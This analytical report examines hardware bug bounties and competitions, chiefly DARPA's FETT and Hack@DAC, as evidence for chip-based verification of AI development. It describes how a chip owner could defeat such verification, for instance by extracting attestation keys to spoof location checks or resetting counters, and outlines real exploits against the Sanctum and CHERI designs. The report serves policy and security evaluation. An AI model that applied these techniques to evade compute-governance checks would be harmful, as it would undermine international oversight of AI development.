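# Bug bounties and hacking competitions against secure processors and hardware designs

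## What these exercises attack, and what AI verification would ask of a chip

Chip makers, universities and governments sometimes invite outsiders to break the chips they make, study or pay for, mainly through bug bounties and hacking competitions. A bug bounty pays outsiders for each valid security flaw they report under published rules. For example, a researcher who finds a way to read a processor's protected memory writes it up, sends it to the maker and collects a fee. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a bug bounty called FETT that opened experimental processors to live attack. A hardware hacking competition is a timed contest in which teams score points for flaws they find in a chip or chip design. In Hack@DAC, for example, teams look for flaws that the organisers planted in chip designs.

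Since about 2023, the results of these exercises have also mattered outside the chip industry. AI policy researchers have proposed chip-based AI verification, which would use security features in or beside AI chips to prove to another party how the chips' owner uses them. Whether that could work depends a good deal on how well such features withstand a determined attacker, and public exercises are among the few places where anyone can watch such attacks.

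### From source code to silicon

A chip starts as source code, which engineers write at register-transfer level (RTL) to state how data moves between registers, the small stores inside a processor. The code often describes a system-on-chip (SoC), one chip that combines processor cores, memory, peripherals and security blocks. At this stage a security flaw looks much like a programming mistake. In *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe a flaw from a deliberately weakened version of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, in which the debug functions that let engineers look inside a chip under development stayed on after the chip had entered its production state. Hack@DAC has competitors attack designs at this stage because engineers can repair a flaw by editing the code and testing it again. Ordinary testing checks whether a design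 does what its specification requires, but Paria and colleagues point out that it rarely checks whether the design also permits something it shouldn't.

Before paying to manufacture a chip, engineers can load its RTL onto an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that takes on whatever circuit the RTL describes. This is called FPGA emulation. The emulated processor runs real software, though more slowly than the final chip would, and people can attack it over a network, as they did in FETT. Engineers can still fix flaws easily by changing the source and loading it again. However, the power draw and electrical margins are those of the FPGA, so emulation gives little evidence about attacks that exploit the physics of the final chip. These include fault injection (disturbing a chip, for example through its voltage, so that it makes an exploitable error) and side-channel attacks that extract secrets from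 a chip's power use or emissions.

Design software then turns the RTL into a network of logic gates and a physical layout, and a factory prints the layout in silicon. Prize challenges on manufactured chips and most vendors' standing bounties take place at this stage. The maker can still update firmware, the low-level code that runs the device, or use it to switch off a faulty feature. But hardware flaws usually stay for the life of the chip, as do flaws in the boot code that the factory burns into read-only memory. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, put the cost of replacing four million of NVIDIA's H100 AI chips at $120 billion, or $30,000 each. Correcting the design also takes time. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, guess that adding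 a change to all the leading AI chip designs would take one to four years.

New flaws can also enter after the source code is written, through an error in the design software or through someone at the factory who alters the layout, so a chip can be flawed even if its RTL is clean. Competitions on source code don't test whether the finished chip matches the RTL. To check this, Baker and colleagues suggest stripping a random sample of chips layer by layer and scanning each layer with an electron microscope.

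### The terms of an exercise

Every exercise has a scope, meaning the targets and kinds of attack that its rules accept and reward. If a bounty pays for attacks by malicious software but excludes anyone who opens the case, then even ten thousand participants finding nothing would not show what a person with a soldering iron can do.

Exercises also differ in what the attackers can see. Open-box testing gives them the design files, while closed-box testing gives them only the working device or its interfaces. A Hack@DAC team reads the RTL, simulates it, and may apply formal verification, which checks mathematically that a design satisfies a stated property in every modelled state. The team then has to name the faulty module, the security property it violates and the sequence of steps that triggers the fault. A team in a closed-box contest gets a board and tries to extract a key by probing the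 board's signals or disturbing its voltage. Paria and colleagues note that a closed-box team may prove that the device is breakable without ever learning which design error was responsible.

Three measures recur in accounts of these exercises: participation (the number of people or teams who took part), payouts (the money organisers paid for accepted reports), and findings (the number of distinct flaws organisers accepted as valid). Payouts can be far less than the money advertised.

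### Root of trust, attestation and protected execution

Most of what AI verification would need from a chip already exists in some form, because cloud customers want similar assurances about the machines they rent.

When a chip powers on, it first runs code stored in read-only memory. That code checks the signature on the next layer of software before handing over control, and each layer checks the next in the same way until the operating system runs. This process is called secure boot. It depends on the root of trust, the small part of the chip that holds keys and checks everything else. If the root of trust fails, the later checks are unreliable. An attacker who defeats a phone's boot code, for instance, can load their own operating system, and every later check then runs on software the attacker chose.

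Remote attestation extends this to someone who is not in the room. It is a signed statement from a chip about what it is and what it is running, which a distant party can check. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, sets out how it works. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes a hash of it, a short number that changes if any part of the software changes, and folds the hash into a running record:

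new record = hash(old record, hash of the next layer)

Software can add to the record but cannot undo earlier additions. The manufacturer also fuses a unique secret key into the chip, which is used to certify the key that signs the record. The remote party verifies the signature, follows a chain of certificates back to the manufacturer, and compares the record with the value that approved software would produce. The H100 supports this process, so a customer can check a rented chip's firmware before sending it anything confidential. The check is reliable only if the chip's secret key stays secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign any record they like.

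A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. The hardware encrypts the memory, so the operator's software can read only scrambled data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* gives the industry definition of "confidential computing" as processing data inside such an environment with attestation. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs a personal AI assistant in a protected area on Amazon's servers. The user can confirm that exactly their own software is running and that Amazon cannot look inside. But if the assistant sends its prompts to an outside company's language model, the environment no longer protects that data once it leaves, even if the hardware has no flaws.

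### What a verifier would want from an AI chip

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that an inspector walking through an AI data centre would find no physical trace that separates permitted from forbidden computation. The evidence has to come from the machines or from the people who run them. Baker and colleagues borrow terms from computer security for the two parties. The Prover claims to comply with a rule, and the Verifier checks that claim. The Prover may be a company or a government, and the rule might limit the computation used to train a model or require particular safety tests before release.

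The hardware would have to establish which chip is answering, and perhaps where it is. One method in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) is to time a chip's replies to trusted servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives *t* seconds after the server's request places the chip within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light; a delay of ten milliseconds puts it at most 1,500 kilometres away. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that an owner who can read out the chip's key can defeat this check by loading the key onto another device, leaving that device near the server to answer, and moving the real chip elsewhere.

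The chip would also have to sign a record of its work. The record could be a count of clock cycles or arithmetic operations, or a certificate that a given model came from given code and data. A signature shows only that the record came from the chip, so the counts themselves must also be correct. O'Gara and colleagues observe that today's AI chips let the user reset their performance counters. The owner must also be unable to discard inconvenient records. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues propose a form of secure boot that the owner cannot turn off, so that the software that writes the certificates is always present.

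The hardware also has to resist alteration. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several grades of resistance. A tamper-resistant device raises the cost of an attack beyond some attackers' budgets, and a tamper-proof one beyond every relevant attacker's. A tamper-evident device can be broken, but an inspector will quickly notice. A tamper-respondent device reacts to tampering, for instance by erasing its keys. The grade needed depends on whether the chip must support checks on past use or guarantees about future use. For checking past use, Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence enough, provided that nobody could alter a large number of devices unnoticed. For guarantees about future use, they want tampering to permanently disable the chip, because the owner could otherwise break the mechanism openly and keep using the chip.

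Most of this has not been built yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that rated the technological readiness of on-chip mechanisms as low because they lacked working prototypes.

Some proposals avoid relying on the AI chip. Baker and colleagues distinguish on-chip features from separate devices beside the chip: network taps that record the data passing between machines, and sensors that measure, for example, power draw. The Verifier compares these measurements with what the Prover has declared. Petrie and Aarne's design, called flexHEG, combines a small processor that monitors the AI chip with an enclosure that protects both from tampering, and some versions could be added to existing hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is another off-chip proposal.

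The choice between on-chip features and a separate device affects which attack exercises are relevant. On-chip features give the fullest view of a computation, but they share a chip with a fast, complicated processor whose maker has commercial reasons to put performance first, and a flaw in them may mean scrapping the whole chip. A separate device can be simple and open to inspection by both sides' experts, and it can be replaced without scrapping the accelerator. Its particular weakness is its connection to the accelerator, because an owner may try to detach the device or route data around it. A bounty on a large processor provides fairly direct evidence about on-chip features, but much weaker evidence about a network tap in a sealed box, since neither the tap nor the box was part of the target.

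### The owner as attacker

Chip security has mostly aimed to protect a device's user from other people. In AI verification, the user may be the attacker. That attacker owns the chip, has physical access to it for years, can open as many samples as necessary, and may have a state's budget. The attacker also benefits from staying undetected and has no reason to report a flaw.

Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that a generation of AI chips stays useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches. During that time the owner can work on the chips unsupervised, with tools such as electron microscopes and focused ion beams, which O'Gara and colleagues say are getting cheaper. An owner of many thousands of chips can destroy some and still have plenty. Chips in large clusters fail often enough to need regular replacement, so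 a few dozen missing ones might not look suspicious.

According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), devices meant to satisfy all sides would have to withstand tampering by state-level adversaries, and their designs would have to be fully open source. An attacker would then have both the design files and the finished chip, while most competitions provide only one. Baker and colleagues go further and consider a government that coordinates the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user against an outside Verifier. Several of the security experts they interviewed said that such scenarios differ from the ones they usually work with.

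A description of the attacker should cover stealth separately. O'Gara and colleagues adopt a three-level scale. Minimally adversarial attackers spend little and are very afraid of being caught, covertly adversarial attackers spend heavily but still want to avoid being caught, and openly adversarial attackers no longer care. A Prover who cheats while a treaty is in force is covertly adversarial. Verifiers know who the Prover is, and the Prover appears to cooperate, as the chip owner does in the scheme that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes.

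The usual bounty hunter is in nearly the opposite position to the chip owner. The hunter works with spare time or a modest budget, often on one or two devices, and stays within the bounty's scope because attacks outside it earn nothing. Most importantly, the hunter is paid to report flaws, whereas a chip owner who reports a flaw to the Verifier loses the advantage it gave.

In one respect, an owner who wants to cheat has a harder job than a bounty hunter, who needs to break only one device once and can destroy it in the process. Baker and colleagues are concerned with violations that use thousands of AI chips for months, so an attack that takes a week at an ion beam for each chip and leaves a mark that a random inspection would catch might win a prize but be useless for cheating. This is only limited reassurance, because dissecting a few samples may reveal a flaw that software can then exploit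 on all the rest. In some schemes, altering a few chips would be enough. O'Gara and colleagues describe a rule that caps the size of a training cluster, which an owner could evade by compromising a small number of devices and using them to pass training results between nominally separate clusters.

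## DARPA's FETT bug bounty: live attack on research processors

Between July and October 2020, DARPA ran its first bug bounty, Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT), which offered outside researchers money to break into a set of experimental processors. *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (DARPA, 2021) reports that more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on the program and found ten valid flaws. DARPA concluded that the new designs had proved their value. Much of the press attention went to one of them, a University of Michigan processor called Morpheus, which nobody broke. The strength of either result as evidence of security depends on what the researchers were allowed to attack and how much effort they spent on each processor.

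### The SSITH processors

The processors came from System Security Integration Through Hardware and Firmware (SSITH), a research programme DARPA started in 2017. Software makers usually fix security flaws one at a time, after someone finds them. SSITH paid research teams to change the processor instead, so that whole classes of software flaws would become useless to attackers.

The programme covered seven classes of weakness, each of which DARPA drew as a cartoon villain for the bounty's website. *Morpheus II* (Austin, Harris and colleagues, 2021) lists them as buffer errors, code injection, numeric errors, faulty permissions, poor management of resources such as memory, cryptographic errors and information leakage. Its example of a buffer error is a program that sets aside five characters of memory and then copies in a longer text. The surplus spills into neighbouring memory and can overwrite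 the address where the processor resumes when the current function ends. An attacker who chooses the text can therefore choose that address and control what the processor does next.

This begins as a programmer's mistake, but DARPA classed it as a hardware weakness because it reasoned that the processor makes the mistake exploitable. A conventional processor follows the overwritten address just as it would the correct one, which DARPA (2020) described as the hardware's "gullibility" towards software. SSITH therefore defined a hardware weakness fairly narrowly, as one that someone could exploit by running software or sending data. The definition excluded attacks with probes, lasers or unstable voltages.

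Four teams supplied designs for the bounty, and their approaches differed a good deal.

SRI International, a non-profit research institute, and the University of Cambridge built CHERI. In an ordinary processor, a pointer is a number that gives a location in memory. CHERI replaces it with a capability, which also records how large an area the program may access and what it may do there. If a program tries to write past the end of that area, the hardware blocks the write.

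MIT's design, Sanctum, is a trusted execution environment that runs sensitive code in protected areas called enclaves. A small piece of privileged firmware, the security monitor, creates the enclaves and checks their signatures.

Lockheed Martin made few changes to the main processor and added a second one beside it. The second processor monitors the instruction stream and flags patterns that look like an attack. The company called this Hardware Architecture Resilience by Design, or HARD.

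Michigan's Morpheus encrypts a program's instructions and pointers and changes the keys from time to time. The encryption hides where things are in memory, which an attacker needs to know to exploit a flaw in the program.

DARPA opened the bounty with five targets, each running software that showed what the protection was for:

| Team | Design | Processor | Operating system | Demonstration software |
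|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | HARD | 32-bit microcontroller | FreeRTOS | Client that fetches updates for an internet-connected device |
| Lockheed Martin | HARD | 64-bit processor | Debian Linux | Voter registration database |
| University of Michigan | Morpheus | 32-bit microcontroller | FreeRTOS | Medical records database |
| MIT | Sanctum | 64-bit processor | Linux | Password manager with its encryption keys in enclaves |
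| SRI and Cambridge | CHERI | 64-bit processor | FreeBSD | Voter registration database |

DARPA planned to add three more targets while the bounty ran. The Michigan team later counted seven processors in all.

Hackers had encountered these designs before FETT. DARPA (2019) announced that it would bring SSITH processors to the DEF CON hacker convention in a demonstration voting booth. FETT gave people three months, rather than the few days that a convention lasts.

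### How the researchers attacked them

Each target was an FPGA emulation in Amazon's cloud, not a manufactured chip, and had a processor core that used RISC-V, an open instruction set. The research company Galois built the test platform. Galois had earlier won a contract worth up to $4.5 million for the first phase of its work on measuring how secure the SSITH designs were.

*Morpheus II*, the conference paper by Harris, Verma and colleagues on Michigan's entry, describes how researchers got access to the designs they wanted to attack. A researcher started a cloud machine, and the platform loaded the chosen processor onto that machine's FPGA. Each researcher therefore had a private copy and could crash it without disturbing anyone else.

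This probably explains why DARPA reported that researchers tested "more than 980 SSITH processors". There were at most eight designs, so the number most likely counts emulated copies. DARPA (2021) later praised the platform for being able to emulate large numbers of processors at once, which fits that reading. If so, the average participant started fewer than two copies.

Synack, the security company that ran the bounty, admitted only people it had vetted. Most were already members of its pool of freelance researchers. Synack also held a qualifying contest in June for newcomers. Over 500 people registered, and 24 earned a "fast pass" into the pool, subject to legal checks. Newcomers therefore made up at most about 4% of the 580 participants.

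The rules in DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty* invited participants to attack the software running on the processors, using any flaw that relied on a hardware weakness SSITH aimed to remove. Participants could attack the demonstration software, in which the teams had deliberately left security holes. DARPA said an attacker could exploit these holes on an unprotected processor, so these attacks tested whether the new hardware would prevent it. Participants could also write a new program with a hole of their own choosing and show that an attacker could exploit it despite the protections claimed for the design.

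Harris and colleagues report that each team had to give participants its software tools and a list of missions ranging from easy to hard, with larger rewards for the harder ones. The complete source code of CHERI and Sanctum was also public, so FETT was close to open-box testing for at least those two designs. However, participants had no physical access to any of the designs.

### How much effort 13,000 hours is

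Thirteen thousand hours sounds like a lot, but it shrinks when divided:

- per researcher: 13,000 ÷ 580 ≈ 22 hours
- per valid flaw: 13,000 ÷ 10 = 1,300 hours
- in total, at 2,000 working hours a year: 13,000 ÷ 2,000 = 6.5 person-years
- per target, over the five at launch: 6.5 ÷ 5 = 1.3 person-years

If the hours covered all seven processors in Michigan's count, each received a little under one person-year of work on average. A company or government that wanted to break one of these designs could match that with three engineers working for four months.

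The average of 22 hours is also less than three working days, and in that time a participant had to learn an unfamiliar processor as well as attack it. DARPA anticipated this problem, explaining in its June announcement (DARPA, 2020) that it had chosen a three-month run because hardware is complicated. Most of Synack's exercises last two weeks or run all year.

The extra time seems to have mattered. FCW's *DARPA's new hardware proves tough to crack* (2020) reported that in August, about halfway through, Keith Rebello, the DARPA manager in charge of both SSITH and FETT, said nobody had yet got past the defences. Unless some reports were still awaiting review, all ten successes came after that. A bounty of the usual two weeks might well have ended with no flaws found, although people do work faster to a shorter deadline. This is a good reason to be careful with any short exercise that finds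 nothing.

### The ten flaws

DARPA rated seven of the ten flaws critical and three high, the top two grades on a standard severity scale. Most of the critical flaws came from interactions between the new hardware, its firmware and the operating system. Each layer relied on the others for certain checks that sometimes none of them performed.

In Synack's *How I hacked my way to the top*, the bounty's leading researcher describes finding four flaws in Sanctum and two in CHERI. If DARPA counted each flaw separately, this researcher found six of the ten it counted.

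The researcher attacking Sanctum first wrote an operating system kernel module, which gave them the powers of someone who already controls the machine. Sanctum should be safe even then. They read MIT's published code for the security monitor and wondered what would happen with two enclaves at once. The monitor checked each enclave's signature but not whether a thread belonged to the enclave it was about to run in, so a thread from a hostile enclave could run inside a protected one and copy out its decrypted memory. A numeric error in the code that handles messages between enclaves also let the researcher write data outside the memory reserved for it. After hours of further work, this flaw too gave access to an enclave's contents.

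CHERI took longer. The researcher studied the processor's definition and the compiler without much success, then turned to the system software that issues capabilities. A library routine that enlarges a program's existing block of memory failed to erase some leftover data in the space it took over, and that data could include a capability for a much larger area. In the final week, the researcher found an operating system function that moved data for a program without checking the program's capability.

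As described, all six flaws were in firmware, a system library or the operating system's kernel, not in the processor's own logic. That made them easier to repair than a flaw in finished silicon, and MIT and the CHERI team often sent the researcher patches to try. But the circuits could work exactly as designed and still protect nothing, because software outside them controlled when the protection was applied.

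The Sanctum flaws are the most relevant to AI verification. A chip owner who wants to cheat controls the operating system, as this researcher did, and attestation from an enclave proves little if the owner can run code inside it. Sanctum was a university prototype, and a commercial product would have had more review, but one outsider broke its protections four times in a few months.

The same account also makes the averages less meaningful. This researcher joined through the June qualifier and was working on the targets by August. At forty hours a week until the end of October, they would have spent roughly 520 hours, or 4% of the total, and found 60% of the flaws. If they had missed the qualifier, DARPA might have reported only four flaws and an even more favourable result. The number of participants is weak evidence of how hard the designs were to break if so much depended on one of them.

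DARPA announced only the total number of flaws, so the other four are harder to place. They must lie in Sanctum, CHERI or Lockheed Martin's designs, because Michigan's team reports none in Morpheus. The ten flaws also can't be turned into a detection rate, because the teams planted holes in the demonstration software, not in the protective hardware, and nobody knew how many flaws the hardware contained.

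DARPA stated in its results announcement that the teams patched four of the ten flaws during the bounty and that Synack's researchers confirmed the patches, but on the bounty's own website it put the number at three. At least six known flaws were still open when the bounty ended, and DARPA left them for SSITH's third phase or for the teams to fix outside the funded work.

### The prize money

Harris and colleagues write that DARPA never disclosed the bounties it paid, though it said publicly that they went up to at least $50,000. The University of Michigan's *DARPA pitted 500+ hackers against this computer chip. The chip won* mentions only "tens of thousands of dollars" on offer, covering all four teams' technologies.

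Other Pentagon bounties have been more open about payouts than FETT, for which nobody can calculate the average reward per flaw. International Business Times reported that 272 hackers found 207 flaws in Hack the Air Force, an earlier bounty on public-facing Air Force systems, which paid over $130,000 in rewards, or around $630 per flaw. *US DoD announced the results of the Hack US bug bounty challenge* (Paganini, 2022) reports $75,000 in rewards and $35,000 in bonuses for a one-week exercise.

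Without payout figures, it is hard to tell whether the money was enough to hold skilled people's attention. If DARPA had paid $50,000 for each of the ten flaws, the total would have been $500,000, or about $38 per hour of participants' work, with most participants earning nothing. The true figure may have been well below that, since rewards rose with the difficulty of the mission and $50,000 was probably near the top. Specialists in processor security could have earned more from consulting, although some, like the leading researcher, clearly took part for the challenge as well.

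The missing figures also make it difficult to compare DARPA's prices with what an attacker would pay. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, Todd Austin, who led the Morpheus team, pointed to Zerodium, a company that buys flaws and passes the details to its clients. He said that its prizes of $200,000 and more were all for remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own code on someone else's machine. Morpheus was built to stop that kind of attack. But Zerodium's prices are for products with many users, and the Morpheus prototype held invented medical records that weren't worth stealing, so breaking it would have had little value outside the bounty.

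### The Morpheus result

The bounty accepted no flaws in Michigan's processor, Morpheus, and the press emphasized this result. IEEE Spectrum opened its interview by saying that 580 researchers had spent 13,000 hours trying to break into "a new kind of processor" and had all failed, but those figures are totals for the entire bounty. New Atlas was more accurate, writing that 525 researchers faced Morpheus "and a range of other processors".

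It is unclear how much of the effort went to Morpheus. Harris and colleagues write that 535 researchers tried to penetrate it and that it was the second most attacked target. These statements are hard to reconcile if the 980 "processors" were emulated copies. If 535 people had each started a copy of Morpheus, it would have accounted for more than half of all copies, and no other target could have had more copies or more attackers. In their conference slides, Austin and colleagues say instead that 535 attackers were "recruited". More likely, 535 people had access to Morpheus and a smaller number made a serious attempt.

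If the ranking is by hours, the second most attacked target received at most half of the total, which is 6,500 hours or a little over three person-years. An even split among seven processors would have given it about 1,860 hours.

The processor attacked in the bounty was also simpler than the original Morpheus, which existed only in simulation. The original encrypted code, pointers to code and pointers to data, and changed its keys every 50 milliseconds. DARPA's launch announcement described the bounty target in those terms, and Michigan's press release compared it to a Rubik's Cube that rearranges itself at every blink. According to Harris and colleagues, the team left out the protection of data pointers to get a working prototype. The version in the bounty, Morpheus II, changed its keys only when it started up or detected a violation such as an illegal memory access, so an attacker who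 avoided triggering a violation faced keys that stayed the same.

Morpheus was unbroken in the bounty, but its designers already knew of attacks in SSITH's classes that it did not stop. For the team's own tests, Harris and colleagues wrote small attack programs for six of the seven classes, and Morpheus II stopped four of them. Of the two that succeeded, one recovered a stored password, and the other exploited an error message that revealed a data pointer. To stop the password attack, Morpheus II would have needed to encrypt the password itself, and the team was still exploring encryption for data other than pointers. To stop the pointer attack, it would have needed the data-pointer protection that the team had dropped.

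For attacks within its remit the design looks much stronger. Harris and colleagues considered an attacker who pieces together a malicious program from fragments of code already in memory and has to find the fragments by trial and error. Each wrong guess crashes the server, and a try takes 14.89 seconds including the restart. On the unprotected processor, finding one fragment takes about 57,500 tries. On Morpheus II the attacker has to guess an encrypted 32-bit address, which takes about 2³² tries:

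- unprotected: 57,500 × 14.89 seconds ≈ 10 days
- Morpheus II: 2³² × 14.89 seconds ≈ 2,000 years

Most of that time is spent restarting the slow emulated processor, which takes 13.6 seconds each time. With an instant restart, the search would take about 175 years. But a complete attack needs several fragments, and every crash changes the keys, so an attacker who had found one fragment would probably lose it while guessing the next. The calculation is convincing for blind guessing, but it doesn't cover an attacker who finds some way to learn the addresses.

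Attackers had narrower access to Morpheus II than to the other designs. They knew the software and its vulnerabilities, and they could build their own programs for Morpheus II to study, but they could reach the target only by sending requests to its web server. The researcher who found the Sanctum and CHERI flaws ran their own code on the machine. Six flaws were found in those two designs and none in Morpheus, but the difference in access means these counts can't fairly rank the three.

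The Michigan team also did not learn why the attackers failed, because the bounty's terms did not allow it to talk to the participants. Harris and colleagues could only say that they "expect" the encryption had stopped attempts to inject or reuse code. Some participants may have got as far as trying this. Others may have given up while still looking for an exploitable vulnerability in the database software, which, with the web server, ran to more than 200,000 lines of code. These two kinds of failure look the same in the results, and only the first is evidence about the processor.

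Towards the end of the bounty, according to Austin and colleagues, the organisers added a "high-value payout" for anyone who could use a flaw in the database to run code on the processor. Nobody claimed it, which is some evidence in Morpheus's favour. The slides don't give the amount or how long the offer stood, so we can't tell how strong that evidence is.

Austin has been more careful than the headlines. He told IEEE Spectrum that he does not generally call Morpheus unhackable, because he thinks it can be hacked, though with great difficulty. He also said that it stops only low-level attacks and would not prevent, for example, SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into an ordinary web request.

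### What DARPA concluded, and what it left untested

Most of the bug reports involved programs that participants wrote to defeat the hardware, rather than the demonstration software with its deliberate holes. Rebello relied mainly on this to argue that the processors were effective against common attacks and that the teams were "raising the bar for attackers".

This argument is reasonable for the uses DARPA had in mind. Someone who attacks a hospital's database over the internet has to work with the software the hospital runs and can't install a vulnerable program of their own. If attackers mostly fail against ordinary flawed software and succeed only with software they wrote themselves, the hospital is safer than before. The argument doesn't apply to a chip's owner, who can install anything. For the owner, the relevant flaws are the ones people found by writing their own programs.

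DARPA's results also lack a comparison group, since the agency did not report how long the same participants would have needed to break the demonstration software on ordinary processors. Austin said that getting into the medical database without Morpheus would have been "quite trivial", which is plausible given the deliberate holes. But evaluating a claim that the hardware made attacks harder requires an estimate of the effort needed with and without it. Giving a team of twenty people a week on each version would have provided at least a rough estimate.

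Everyone worked through a network connection to a data centre, so nobody could attack a processor physically, for example by disturbing its voltage or measuring its power use. The Morpheus II team explicitly excluded fault injection, changes to the start-up sequence and tampering with the random number generator from the threats it considered.

Researchers have since begun to look at this for CHERI. *Biting the CHERI bullet* reports a multi-team evaluation of the design for defence use, which focused mostly on what adopting CHERI requires.

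In *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025), the evaluators also considered the risks that CHERI itself introduces. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) examines physical faults. For that study, researchers modified a software emulator so that they could flip bits in a capability on command or skip the check that should block a forbidden write. This method can show what an attacker would gain from a well-placed fault, but not how hard it is to cause that fault in a real chip.

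FETT tested emulated processors, which also leaves open how secure the designs would be in silicon. The CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, advises organisers of its bounties to test the system in actual use wherever they can. In its experience, supposedly exact test copies always differ in small ways, so owners pay for flaws that the real system doesn't have and miss others that it does. FETT had no system in actual use to test. The Morpheus II prototype ran at 50 megahertz, far slower than a commercial processor, and a faster version would need a new physical layout, which could introduce new errors. Rebello told The Daily Swig that DARPA would manufacture a SSITH processor, though he described the purpose as evaluating its performance.

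In June 2021 DARPA released the test platform as open source, and it may stay in use longer than the processors tested on it. The release included the tools for measuring security and the demonstration systems, which by then included a simplified car. Other groups can now load a processor design onto cloud FPGAs and let a crowd attack it from anywhere. The release also includes the ordinary RISC-V processors that the SSITH teams started from, but not the protections they added. Outsiders can use it to measure how quickly people break an unprotected processor, a comparison that FETT lacked. To repeat the attack on a protected processor, they would need the design from the team that built it.

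## Hack@DAC: competitions with planted flaws

Hack@DAC's organisers plant flaws in the chip design themselves, so the competition, unlike FETT, can produce a detection rate, the share of known flaws that attackers find. The competition began in 2018 at the Design Automation Conference (DAC), a yearly meeting on chip design methods and software, and the organisers have since run sister events at three other conferences. The fullest results come from 2018, when competitors found about half of the planted flaws during an eight-hour final.

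### How the competition works

Intel, the Technical University of Darmstadt and Texas A&M University prepare the target together by adding some security features to an open-source SoC and planting flaws in it. They then give the teams the altered RTL. Teams may come from companies, universities or both, and DAC's 2025 rules let them use any tool or technique.

According to *HardFails* (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2019), the organisers prepared the 2018 target by putting a password lock on the JTAG port, which engineers use to debug a chip, and restricting access to certain peripherals. For the final, they also added a block of cryptographic circuits. They then gave the teams three security goals: an unprivileged program must not gain privileges, the JTAG port must withstand an attacker with physical access to the device, and malicious software must not be able to disable the chip. The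 teams needed goals like these to tell a flaw from a design choice.

The attacker in this model can read the RTL and run ordinary programs on the chip. Dessouky and colleagues excluded most attacks that need physical access, but they included the JTAG port because the device's own user may be the attacker and may want to unlock it to steal the manufacturer's secrets. An AI chip's owner who wants to cheat is in much the same position, but has other options besides the debug port.

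In 2018, each report had to locate the flaw and give its security impact, the kind of attacker who could use it and a proposed fix. The 2023 edition gave bonus points for clever automation, according to SIGDA's *2023 Hardware Security Challenge Contest @ Design and Automation Conference (HACK@DAC)*. DAC's 2025 scoring counted the number and severity of the flaws, whether the team could exploit them, and how far it had automated the search. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a team found the most flaws.

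Hack@DAC has two rounds. In 2025, the first ran remotely from 9 March to 30 April, and the selected teams competed in the final at the conference from 22 to 24 June.

The competition exists partly to train people. Daniel Holcomb, a co-organiser from the University of Massachusetts, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Hacking SoC IP Under Pressure* (2019) that students lacked a suitable place to learn to review a design for security. The results are therefore mostly evidence of what capable students can do in a limited time.

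### What competitors found in 2018

The first competition drew 54 teams, 47 from universities and seven from companies. They spent two months on a fairly simple design called Pulpino. The final used PULPissimo, a related but more complex design. Dessouky and colleagues, several of whom organised the event, published a list of 31 flaws in PULPissimo and marked the ones that competitors had found. They then tried to detect the same 31 flaws with JasperGold, a formal verification platform that Intel and other chip makers use.

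| | JasperGold caught it | JasperGold missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors found it | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| Competitors missed it | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 15 | 16 | 31 |

Competitors found 61% of the flaws and JasperGold found 48%. Together they found 26 of the 31, but only eight were found by both. Three of the five flaws that both missed were in the added cryptographic block: it didn't work, it used an insecure hash function, and it kept its AES key in unprotected memory. Of the other two, one disabled a security-enhanced version of the processor core and the other made a group of general-purpose pins always appear to be enabled.

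The 61% figure overstates the competitors' detection rate. The list contains 21 planted flaws and ten native ones, which were already in PULPissimo. The native flaws are on the list because competitors reported them, so counting them as successes raises the rate. Competitors found 10 of the 21 planted flaws, or 48%.

Even this figure is slightly uncertain because the paper's text and table differ on four flaws. Two are listed as native in one and planted in the other. The table marks the other two as missed, but according to the text, one team's tests found them. Depending on which version is right, the rate for planted flaws is between 45% (9 of 20) and 55% (12 of 22).

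Dessouky and colleagues write that 54 teams detected only 61% of the flaws, which suggests a much longer search than the one that produced the list. The list covers PULPissimo, which was the target for eight hours. The two months of remote work went into Pulpino, for which they give no count. They also don't report how many teams took part in the final, though 14 of 44 did a year later. So the 2018 figures don't show what share of the flaws a team would find if it had months to look. Nor do they show how many teams found each flaw, which would help in estimating how many flaws no team found.

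All the teams relied on reading the code, usually combined with simulation. One tried an open-source formal verification tool but reported little success, because the tool could not handle the complete chip and required expertise that the team lacked. Another found four flaws by writing small C programs that tried to read and write protected memory. Several teams began with the debug interfaces, since an attacker would probably begin there too.

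JasperGold's 48% detection rate is closer to a best case, because Dessouky and colleagues knew what each flaw was and where to find it, and they chose the technique that suited it. Even so, they could write a security property for only 17 of the 31 flaws. They caught 15 of those 17, so 14 of the 16 misses were flaws for which the tool had no property to check. JasperGold also ran out of memory and crashed when they loaded the whole chip, but the main obstacle for most of the missed flaws was stating what the chip must never do in terms the tool could handle. An engineer who didn't already know the flaws would have found this harder.

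### Three of the flaws

Most teams easily found a flaw in PULP_SECURE, the PULPissimo setting that controls privilege checks. In two modules, the organisers had replaced it with a similar name, PULP_SEC, which was permanently set to "true". Software could then write to the registers that control interrupts without being in secure mode. This allowed an attacker to install their own interrupt handler, the code that runs when a device signals the processor.

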